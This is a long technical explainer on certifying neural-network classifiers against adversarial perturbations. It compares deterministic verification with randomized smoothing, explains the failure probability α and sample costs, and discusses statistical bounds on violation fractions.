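# When a high-probability robustness guarantee can replace a deterministic one

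## What the two kinds of guarantee say

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier will keep its answer when its input changes by a small amount. A deterministic certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the network's output. A high-probability certificate covers the same perturbations but rests partly on a random sample, so there is a small, stated chance that it is false. High-probability certificates work on networks too large for deterministic ones. Whether they are good enough for an aircraft or a medical device depends on which event the stated probability describes.

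### Classifiers and small perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score.

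Networks that do well on ordinary test images can fail on images that look identical to them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard case, in which an adversary changes a correctly classified image too slightly for the human eye to notice, yet the network puts the altered image in a different class. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many training methods as defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. For such a defence, researchers can report only that a particular attack found no adversarial examples. Certificates are meant to end this cycle by ruling out every attack within a bound, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

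The bound needs a measure of distance. A common choice is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, 100 pixels to shift by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels to shift by 8 steps. Another choice is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel. A classifier is locally robust at an input within distance r if it assigns every point closer than r the same class as the input. The property is local because it applies to one input at a time, so certifying a thousand test images takes a thousand certificates.

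A certificate also concerns whether a prediction can change, not whether it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Such a classifier is useless, yet it has a certificate at every input. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class.

### How a deterministic certifier works

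In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the task as a minimisation. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and the task is to find its smallest value within the permitted distance. If that value is above zero for every rival, no perturbation within that distance can change the answer.

The bound contains too many points to test one by one, so certifiers reason about all of them at once. One approach bounds each layer's outputs in turn. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and the permitted perturbations let a vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The certifier passes this interval to the next layer and repeats the process until it has an interval for each final margin. The method is fast, but its intervals can be wider than necessary because it treats a and b as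 if they varied independently. If a later neuron subtracts two quantities that always rise and fall together, the true result barely changes while the computed interval widens. This excess width accumulates over many layers, and the certifier can fail to certify an input that is robust. Better versions pass forward linear functions of the input instead of intervals, which keeps track of some of these dependencies.

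The other approach searches case by case. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once the certifier fixes which of these happens at every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and finding the exact minimum is easy. But 50 undecided neurons already give more than 10¹⁵ cases, so modern tools combine the two approaches in a scheme called branch and bound. They first compute bounds that are quick to obtain, and split a neuron into its two cases only where those bounds are inconclusive.

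A verification tool is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example inside the bound. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question, so that a failure to certify means an adversarial example exists. Bounding alone is sound but incomplete. Exhaustive search is both sound and complete, but Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids explosive running times on the hardest instances as networks grow. Soundness matters much more for safety, because an unsound tool can give false assurance, while incompleteness only means that some robust inputs go uncertified.

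Deterministic tools have improved a lot. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track with no incorrect results, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The competition's networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. These counts somewhat overstate what the tools can handle, because the kind of network matters as much as its size. Vision transformers, a newer architecture, are so hard to verify that the team contributing a set of them cut them down to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters.

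One entrant, SobolBox, sampled points spread evenly over the permitted region, refined the worst of them by local search, and reported that the property held if it found no violation. Its developer labels these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 55 results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. That count rose to 437 when they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than about one part in a million. Testing points, however many, doesn't prove anything about the points between them. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its certificates cover every point within the bound because a theorem extends the result to the points that weren't sampled.

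### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing first replaces the original network, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier would return most often over all possible draws of random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel. The noise is much larger than the perturbations that the certificate will cover so, roughly speaking, it drowns them out.

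Cohen and colleagues proved how far this protection reaches. In the two-class case, suppose that the base classifier returns class A on noisy copies of an image with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at every point closer to the image than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. R is the certified radius.

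Perturbing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. All we know about the base classifier is that its A region contains at least a share p of the original cloud, so the worst case is the region that meets this condition while containing as little as possible of the shifted cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, shows that this region has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift and lies on the side away from it. For this worst classifier the problem has only one dimension, and the probability of A after a shift of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier that meets the condition gives A at least this probability, so it also keeps its majority for A under any shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

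If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16, where 2.326 is the 99% point of the normal distribution. An attack of that size, such as shifting 1,000 pixels by about 9 steps out of 255 each, would not change the answer. After a shift of 1.0, the worst-case probability of A is Φ(0.326), about 63%, so A still wins. After a shift of 1.2, it is about 47%, and the answer could change. The radius grows slowly as p approaches 1. With the same noise, it is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.55 for p = 0.999.

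With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top answer's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up reduces this to the simple formula.

The theorem is attractive because it assumes nothing about the base classifier's size, architecture or training. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence worked at that scale. It was both correct and certified within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on 49% of test images. However, the noise reduces accuracy. Without any attack, the classifier was right on 67% of images with σ = 0.25 and on 44% with σ = 1.0. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version.

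The theorem itself is deterministic. Although p is a probability, the network, the image and σ fix its value, so anyone who knew it would have a deterministic certificate. For a neural network, however, nobody can compute p exactly. The certifier instead runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and uses the counts to derive a lower bound, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues mostly used α = 0.001.

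If the true p in the example were 0.98 and an unlucky sample gave a lower bound of 0.99, the certifier would issue a radius of 1.16, but the theorem supports only 1.03. The theorem does not cover perturbations between those two lengths. The smoothed classifier's prediction may still stay the same there, because its base classifier need not be the worst case, so an overestimate of p does not always produce a false certificate. α is therefore an upper bound on the chance of a false certificate, and the true chance may well be lower.

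### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The word "probabilistic" causes much confusion in this field because it can refer to at least three different probabilities. Li and colleagues use "probabilistic verification" for methods such as smoothing, where the claim covers all perturbations and the only chance of error comes from the certifier's random sampling. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, uses "probabilistic guarantees" for claims that a property holds with a certain probability. It warns that such guarantees may miss rare events and that they depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs. The warning is sound for those guarantees, but a smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, however rare, and needs no assumption about which perturbations will occur.

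The first is the certification error α, the upper limit on the probability that the certifier issues a false certificate. Only the certifier's own noise draws are random, so an adversary cannot push the error above α by choosing a difficult input, provided the draws are fresh and unpredictable. Li and colleagues' formal definition requires the verifier to refuse a certificate with probability at least 1 − α for every input that has an adversarial example inside the bound. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can still choose a perturbation that brings the noisy votes close to an even split, and the deployed classifier, which also has to sample, will then often abstain. This reduces availability but does not make any certificate false.

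The violation fraction, ε, is the share of random perturbations, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses, that make the network fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) introduced it as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, for cases where it is infeasible to prove whether any perturbation causes a failure, or where some perturbation does. A violation fraction of one in a million is reassuring about sensor noise, but it is meaningless against an adversary who deliberately picks a perturbation that makes the network fail. Some papers report the complement. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), for instance, defines probabilistic robustness as the proportion of perturbed inputs that keep their label.

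Webb and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that violations are rare. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, agrees, and links worst-case robustness to security and the violation fraction to safety and reliability. Zhao also notes that randomized smoothing is a worst-case method, even though it uses random perturbations. A single guarantee can involve both probabilities, because an analyst usually has to estimate the violation fraction by sampling as well. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes the resulting statement about the probability that a probability lies below a threshold.

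Safety engineers use a third quantity, the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, per mile or per demand. The situations that the system meets in service are random, and an adversary who can influence them can raise the rate. The unit depends on whether the system runs continuously or acts only on demand. Zhao's examples are flight control software, for which engineers count failures per unit of time, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, for which they use the probability of failure per demand.

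In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define the per-demand version for a classifier as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. Each input's probability is its chance of turning up in use, and software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. The sum includes wrong answers that no perturbation caused, so a perfectly certified network can still have a high failure rate. Safety ultimately depends on the failure rate of the whole system because, as Zhao stresses, a backup channel or a human supervisor may catch the network's mistake before it does harm.

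No fixed formula converts one of these three probabilities into another. Suppose a vehicle certifies ten camera frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. With α at 0.001, up to 36 of those certificates an hour may be false on average. Whether they lead to many accidents or none depends on how often a harmful perturbation arrives on exactly those frames, and on what the rest of the vehicle does with a wrong label. A safety engineer therefore needs to decide which of the three probabilities must be small, and how small.

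## How small the failure probability of smoothing can be made

The certification error α is the only one of the three probabilities that a certifier can choose. Smoothing papers usually set it to 0.001 by convention, which seems far too high for an aircraft. Making α a million times smaller takes only about three or four times as many samples, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

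### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Cohen and colleagues use two algorithms. CERTIFY finds a class and a certified radius for an input. PREDICT finds only the class, which takes far fewer samples. CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and note which class comes up most often. This is the candidate class.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, usually n = 100,000, and count how many of them the base classifier puts in the candidate class.
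3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p, the true probability of the candidate class under noise.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means issuing no certificate.

A wrong guess in the first step does little harm. If the candidate is not the majority class, its true probability is at most one half, so the lower bound will almost always be below one half and CERTIFY will abstain. This is why 100 samples are enough for the first step.

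The second sample has to be fresh, though. Suppose the base classifier splits exactly evenly between two classes. Whichever class leads in a sample will look more common than it is. If the certifier chose the leading class and computed the bound from the same sample, overestimating either class could produce a false certificate, and the probability of one could double to 2α. Choosing the class from a separate, earlier sample prevents this.

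The third step uses the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. Suppose k of the n noisy copies land in the candidate class. The certifier rules out a possible value q for the true probability p if, were q correct, the chance of k or more agreements would be at most α. The lower bound is the smallest value not ruled out. It can exceed p only if the certifier rules out p itself, which happens with probability at most α. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin), so the guarantee holds for any number of samples.

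With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. PREDICT is meant for everyday use and is much faster. It runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the image and compares the counts of the two most common classes. If a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability α or less, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's is at most α.

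For example, if 100 copies split between two classes and α is 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so accuracy was only slightly lower, at 65% compared with 69% for 10,000 copies. Each prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

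Sampling error can therefore make a deployed system's certificate false or make PREDICT return the wrong class on a later query. Each error has its own α, and the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of the two. PREDICT's error probability is also easy to reduce. At α = 10⁻⁹, the leading class needs 81 votes out of 100 instead of 67. PREDICT will abstain more often, but drawing more copies can offset this.

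### The price of a smaller α

The easiest case to work through is an input on which all the noisy copies agree. (The figures in this example follow from the formulas and come from no published experiment.) If the true probability were q, all n copies would agree with probability qⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of q at which this equals α, so the bound is α^(1/n) and the certified radius is

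R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. No input can get a larger radius at this setting, however robust the classifier's prediction is there. For σ = 0.5 the maximum radius is 1.91. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with that noise level had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and, because of this limit, zero at radius 2.0.

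Lowering α to 10⁻⁹ with the same sample gives a bound of 0.9998 and a radius of 3.53σ. At α = 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and a typical target in cryptography, the bound is 0.9991 and the radius is 3.13σ. With the same 100,000 runs of the network, lowering α from 0.001 to 2⁻¹²⁸ therefore reduces the radius by 18%, from 3.81σ to 3.13σ.

The certifier can instead keep the same radius and draw more samples. When all copies agree, the bound depends only on ln(1/α)/n, so n must grow in proportion to ln(1/α). Keeping a radius of 3.81σ takes 3 times as many samples at α = 10⁻⁹ and about 13 times as many at α = 2⁻¹²⁸. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 hardware, these take about five and a half minutes and 24 minutes per image, respectively.

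Most inputs are less clear-cut. Suppose 80% of the copies agree. The bound is then close to

0.8 − z √(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. This is the approximation that Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, use to study how the radius depends on n. For α = 0.001, z is 3.09, which gives a bound of 0.796 and a radius of 0.83σ. For α = 10⁻⁹, z is 6.0 and the radius is 0.81σ. For α = 2⁻¹²⁸, z is 13.1 and the radius is 0.78σ. If the true probability is exactly 0.8, even an infinite sample would give only 0.84σ.

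| α | Radius if all 100,000 copies agree | Radius if 80,000 agree | Samples needed to keep 3.81σ | Samples needed to keep 0.83σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 0.83σ | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 0.82σ | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 0.81σ | 300,000 | 380,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.34σ | 0.80σ | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3.13σ | 0.78σ | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |

Inputs on which the base classifier is almost evenly split are the exception. When 51% of the noisy samples agree, the radius is 0.013σ at α = 0.001 and about a tenth of that at 10⁻⁹, and at 2⁻¹²⁸ CERTIFY abstains. The loss is small in absolute terms, because the radius was already close to zero at α = 0.001.

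The width of the confidence interval is the gap between the observed share and the bound. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives this width as roughly proportional to √(p(1−p) log(1/α)/n) for ordinary values of p and to log(1/α)/n for p very close to 1. In both cases, keeping the width fixed as α shrinks requires increasing n roughly in proportion to log(1/α).

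Experiments agree with this. Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with 100,000 samples per image and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. Seferis and colleagues kept the confidence level fixed and cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 100. This commonly reduced the radius by about 20%, which they consider a small loss for the time saved. If all 100,000 samples receive the same label, accepting the same 20% reduction gives a radius of 3.05σ with an α of about 10⁻⁵⁰. At that level, faults in floating-point arithmetic or in the random number generator are much more likely to cause a false certificate than an unlucky sample is.

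### Dividing α correctly

The stated α is correct only if the certifier accounts for every quantity it estimates. The simple radius formula needs one estimate, the probability of the top class. The sharper formula also uses the probability of the runner-up, which lets it certify some inputs whose top class gets less than half the votes. But the runner-up is not known in advance, so the certifier needs upper bounds that hold for all the classes at once.

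Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the certifier must therefore divide α by the number of classes. They argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, divided it incorrectly. In their counterexample to dividing it by two, the intervals can miss the true probabilities at a rate above α. This objection does not apply to Voráček's main results, which use the simple formula.

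Dividing α correctly among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet takes only roughly twice as many samples when α is 0.001, which leaves 10⁻⁶ for each class. Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of samples further by using a small first sample to merge the rarer classes into one group, so that α is typically divided among only three to five groups.

Seferis and colleagues' pseudocode contains a different mistake. It uses the same sample to pick the majority class and count its votes, the shortcut that can double the failure probability when two classes are evenly matched. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but an auditor has to look for them because they don't change the stated α.

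### Many certificates

A system in service may need a very large number of certificates. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if a certifier runs m times with error probability α each time, the probability that it issues any false certificate is at most mα, even if the errors are not independent.

Among a billion certificates with α = 10⁻³, up to a million could be false on average, and the union bound gives no useful limit on the chance of at least one error. With α = 10⁻¹⁸, the probability that any of them is false is at most 10⁻⁹. By the logarithmic rule, this α requires about six to eight times as many samples per certificate as the customary setting.

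If nobody knows how many certificates the system will need, the certifier can reduce α as it goes. To keep the probability of any false certificate in the whole series to at most δ, it can set α to δ/(k(k+1)) for the k-th certificate. These values add up to no more than δ, however long the system runs. With δ = 0.001, the billionth certificate gets an α of about 10⁻²¹, which takes about seven times the customary number of samples if all the copies agree. δ applies to the whole series, and converting it to a rate per hour of operation requires further assumptions about how the system uses its certificates.

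A milder form of the same problem affects certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a classifier is both correct and robust at a given radius. The measured share may include a few images that were wrongly certified. If the smoothed classifier is not robust at an image, CERTIFY will wrongly certify it with probability at most α. With 500 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of such errors is at most 0.5.

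Cohen and colleagues prove a correction for this. If A is the measured share and m is the number of images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

[A − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The paper applied the formula to 500 ImageNet images with α and ρ both at 0.001 and found a negligible difference between the reported and guaranteed figures. At radius 0.5, for example, the reported 49% becomes a guaranteed 48%.

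### What α says about a certificate already issued

The failure probability α describes the certification procedure before it draws its samples, so α = 0.001 does not mean that a particular certificate has a 99.9% chance of being true. Once issued, a certificate is either true or false, and Voráček notes that confidence intervals offer no guarantee after the fact about any individual estimate. To put a probability on a particular certificate, an engineer would also need to know how common robust inputs are.

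Suppose a certifier checks 10,000 inputs at a radius fixed in advance, and the smoothed classifier is robust at that radius on only 100 of them. Suppose also that CERTIFY certifies all 100. At α = 0.001, it may certify each of the other 9,900 with probability up to 0.001, which gives up to 9.9 false certificates on average. About 9% of the certificates issued could then be false. If 9,000 of the inputs were robust instead, only about one certificate in 9,000 would be false. Lowering α reduces the share of false certificates in both cases. At α = 10⁻⁹, the first system would issue only about one false certificate for every ten million true ones.

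The example is pessimistic, because the chance of error comes close to α only for inputs whose true radius falls just short of the required one. An input whose true agreement is 99% supports a radius of 2.33σ. It would receive a false certificate for 3.81σ only if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, which has probability below 10⁻⁴³⁶. When a certificate based on this many samples is false, it almost always overstates the radius by a very small amount. An engineer who requires slightly less than the certified radius therefore faces a much lower chance of error than α.

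For the most robust inputs, the chance of error is exactly zero, because the Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds α^(1/n) and so cannot overestimate a p larger than this. Voráček treats the unused error probability as waste and proposes a randomized version of the bound that errs with probability exactly α for every p. This version gives larger radii, mainly on near-unanimous inputs, by giving up the standard bound's extra margin of safety, which is reasonable on a benchmark but odd for a safety case.

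### Sampling until the answer is clear

A fixed sample of 100,000 is far more than most inputs need. Voráček gives the example of deciding whether a probability is above or below 0.4 when its true value is 0.5. After only 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong decision is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

On other inputs, the radius certified from 100,000 samples falls just short of the required one. The certifier cannot draw more samples and test again, because the first test has already used up all of the allowed failure probability α. Each further attempt adds to the chance of a false certificate, so rerunning CERTIFY until it passes would invalidate the 1 − α guarantee.

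Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence. The certifier updates its range for p as the samples come in, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these ranges contain the true value. It can therefore stop as soon as the answer is clear, or keep sampling indefinitely, without the failure probability exceeding α.

Voráček builds such sequences in two ways. One updates the range each time the sample size doubles and gives the k-th update an error allowance of α/(k(k+1)), so that the total never exceeds α. The other assigns a hypothetical gambler to every possible value q of the true probability. Each gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether the next noisy copy will land in the candidate class, at odds that would be fair if q were correct. If q is correct, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the certifier rules q out when that happens.

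The betting method also gives an intuitive reason why a smaller α requires few extra samples. If q is wrong, a good betting strategy makes the fortune grow exponentially with the number of samples. A smaller α requires a larger fortune to reject q, but because of this exponential growth, the number of samples needed increases only logarithmically in 1/α.

Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The task was to decide whether each image was certifiably robust at a fixed radius.

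| Average samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Doubling | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Earlier adaptive method (Horváth and colleagues, 2022) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |

These are averages, and an image close to the required radius can take many more samples. Still, if a millionfold reduction in α roughly triples the number of samples here too, the betting method would need between 1,600 and 6,500 per image on average, well below the 100,000 that researchers customarily use for an α of 0.001.

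### Cheaper certificates that hold only on average

Even a few thousand runs per input are too many for some systems. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose replacing most of the sampling with a quick check, which they call a proxy certificate. The check can be as simple as testing whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold.

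Setting the threshold requires a few hundred unlabelled inputs typical of those the system will receive. The full smoothing certificate is run on each, and an error is any input that the full certificate rejects but the quick check accepts. The threshold is the least strict one that keeps these errors rare enough, with a correction for the perturbation an adversary might add.

This gives a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over future inputs. In the experiments, the target was an average error rate of at most 5%, where an error means approving an input whose prediction an adversary has flipped. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The quick check approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and its measured error rate was 2.3%.

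Running the full certificate only on images that failed the quick check took 829 runs per image and approved 72.4% of images, 2.3 percentage points more than full smoothing. This difference matches the measured error rate, so the extra approvals are ones that full smoothing would have refused.

The guarantee still covers the worst perturbation of each input, but its 5% error rate is an average over inputs, whereas smoothing's α applies to any input, including one that an adversary has picked. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate can be higher for rare classes or in particular regions of the input space, and an adversary who can choose which inputs to attack could target those. The rate can also exceed 5% if the inputs in deployment differ from the calibration set, or if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. The measured rate was 5.8% for a vision transformer at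 radius zero.

The error rate is also much harder to reduce than α. The calibration rule adds one to the number of errors found and divides by the number of calibration inputs plus one. With 500 inputs, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is therefore about 0.2%, even if it finds no errors. A target of 10⁻⁹ would take at least a billion calibration inputs, each with its own full certificate. The computation grows in proportion to one over the target, whereas for smoothing it grows with the logarithm of one over the target. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest their method for tasks where a known error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or deciding when to run the full certificate.

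## Certificates that cover most perturbations instead of all

A common alternative to smoothing gives a weaker guarantee. It limits, with high confidence, the violation fraction ε, which is the share of random perturbations that cause a failure. Failures may still exist anywhere within the perturbation bound. The method works on any network without smoothing it, and on any change that a computer can simulate, such as rotation or glare. However, showing by plain sampling that ε is very small takes an enormous number of runs, and even a very small ε does not stop an adversary from finding the failures that remain.

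### The zero-failure bound

The simplest test draws n random perturbations and runs the network on each. Suppose that none causes a failure. If the true violation fraction were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The tester rules out every ε that would make the result less likely than α. All the remaining values satisfy

ε ≤ ln(1/α)/n.

For 99.9% confidence, α is 0.001 and ln(1/α) is 6.9. It therefore takes 6,900 runs without a failure to show that ε is at most one in a thousand, and 6.9 billion to show that it is at most 10⁻⁹. At the speed of CERTIFY on 2019 hardware, 6.9 billion runs take about 88 days for a single image. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 9.2 billion.

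Higher confidence requires few extra samples here, as it does in smoothing, because n depends on α only through its logarithm. Reducing ε increases n much faster, in proportion to 1/ε.

| Target | Runs to show that ε is at most the target (99.9% confidence) | Runs for smoothing to lower α to the target (radius 3.81σ, all copies agree) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 200,000 |
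| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 300,000 |

Smoothing avoids the 1/ε growth in the number of samples because it only needs a clear majority of noisy copies to agree, even if failures under noise are not rare. When all 100,000 copies agree at α = 0.001, the smoothed classifier gets its radius of 3.81σ, but the base classifier gets only a guarantee that at most 7 in 100,000 randomly perturbed copies receive a different label.

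### Why a tiny violation fraction does not stop an adversary

Failures that random noise almost never hits can still be very close. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) shows this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that the network gets wrong, σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For μ = 10⁻⁹, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −6.0, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 6σ of a failure.

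The proof works by expanding the failure region outwards in every direction. In the general form given in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), a region with probability Φ(a) has a probability of at least Φ(a + r) after it expands by r standard deviations. For a region with probability 10⁻⁹, a = −6. After expanding by 6 standard deviations, it covers at least Φ(0), or half, of the noisy copies, and after expanding by 9.1, at least 99.9% of them. Among regions that start with the same probability, one with a flat boundary gains probability most slowly.

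These distances are much smaller than the typical length of the noise, which is σ times the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 388σ, roughly 65 times the distance to a failure. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 6σ spread evenly over the image changes each value by about one step out of 255.

Noise seldom reaches the failures because its direction is random. Its component along any particular direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and exceeds 6σ about once in a billion draws. But an adversary can put the whole perturbation into the direction that leads to the failures. Reducing ε further hardly helps, since the distance to the failures is still only 8.8σ at ε = 10⁻¹⁸.

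The same formula gives the certified radius for smoothing, so at this violation fraction, no perturbation of the original image shorter than 6σ can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. The base classifier does not have this guarantee.

The inequality applies to noisy copies, and the clean image may be further from a failure. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean image is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues tested whether five neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet behave similarly. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest failure with a gradient-based attack. Most images had a failure at about the distance the linear formula predicts. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose failures were further away than predicted.

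In one ImageNet example with noise of σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189, and found an image misclassified as another class at only 0.024.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Several methods try to avoid billions of runs. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Each perturbation gets a score for how close it comes to causing a failure. The algorithm keeps the perturbations that score above a cut-off, for example the top tenth, copies them to restore the original number, and moves each copy at random without letting its score fall below the cut-off. It repeats this with a higher cut-off each round until the scores reach the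 failure level. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimated violation fraction, so a fraction of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine rounds if each round keeps a tenth.

Any failure the algorithm finds is a genuine counterexample. If it finds none, it returns zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, but that zero is only a statistical estimate. The algorithm could miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by low scores, because nothing would lead the samples there. Cohen and colleagues considered using the technique to estimate robustness to noise but decided against it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

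*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) uses the size of the changes in the network's output as well as the number of failures. Let d be half the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities, and let Z be the largest change that a random transformation causes in any class probability. The label cannot change while Z is below d. For any positive t, a Chernoff bound limits the violation fraction to the average of e^(tZ) divided by e^(td).

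The algorithm estimates this average from 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 for safety. These 6,000 runs can certify violation fractions as small as 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the zero-failure bound could certify only about 10⁻³. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the algorithm certified 64.6% of images at 10⁻¹⁰ for an ordinarily trained network, which classified 73.4% of images correctly at every rotation on a test grid.

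The saving depends on assuming that e^(tZ) does not vary too much, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Rare failures can break this assumption without appearing in the sample. Suppose one rotation in 10,000 flips the label and the rest barely affect the output. A sample of 6,000 rotations misses all the bad ones more than half the time, and the algorithm could then certify a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ when the true probability is 10⁻⁴.

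The published results also hint at a problem. For combined scaling and brightness changes on CIFAR-10, the method certified 10.4% of images at 10⁻¹⁰ for the ordinarily trained network, but only 10.2% survived every setting on the grid. Failures at the edge of the permitted range could explain this, so the gap does not prove that a certificate was wrong. Pautov and colleagues leave worst-case robustness to future work.

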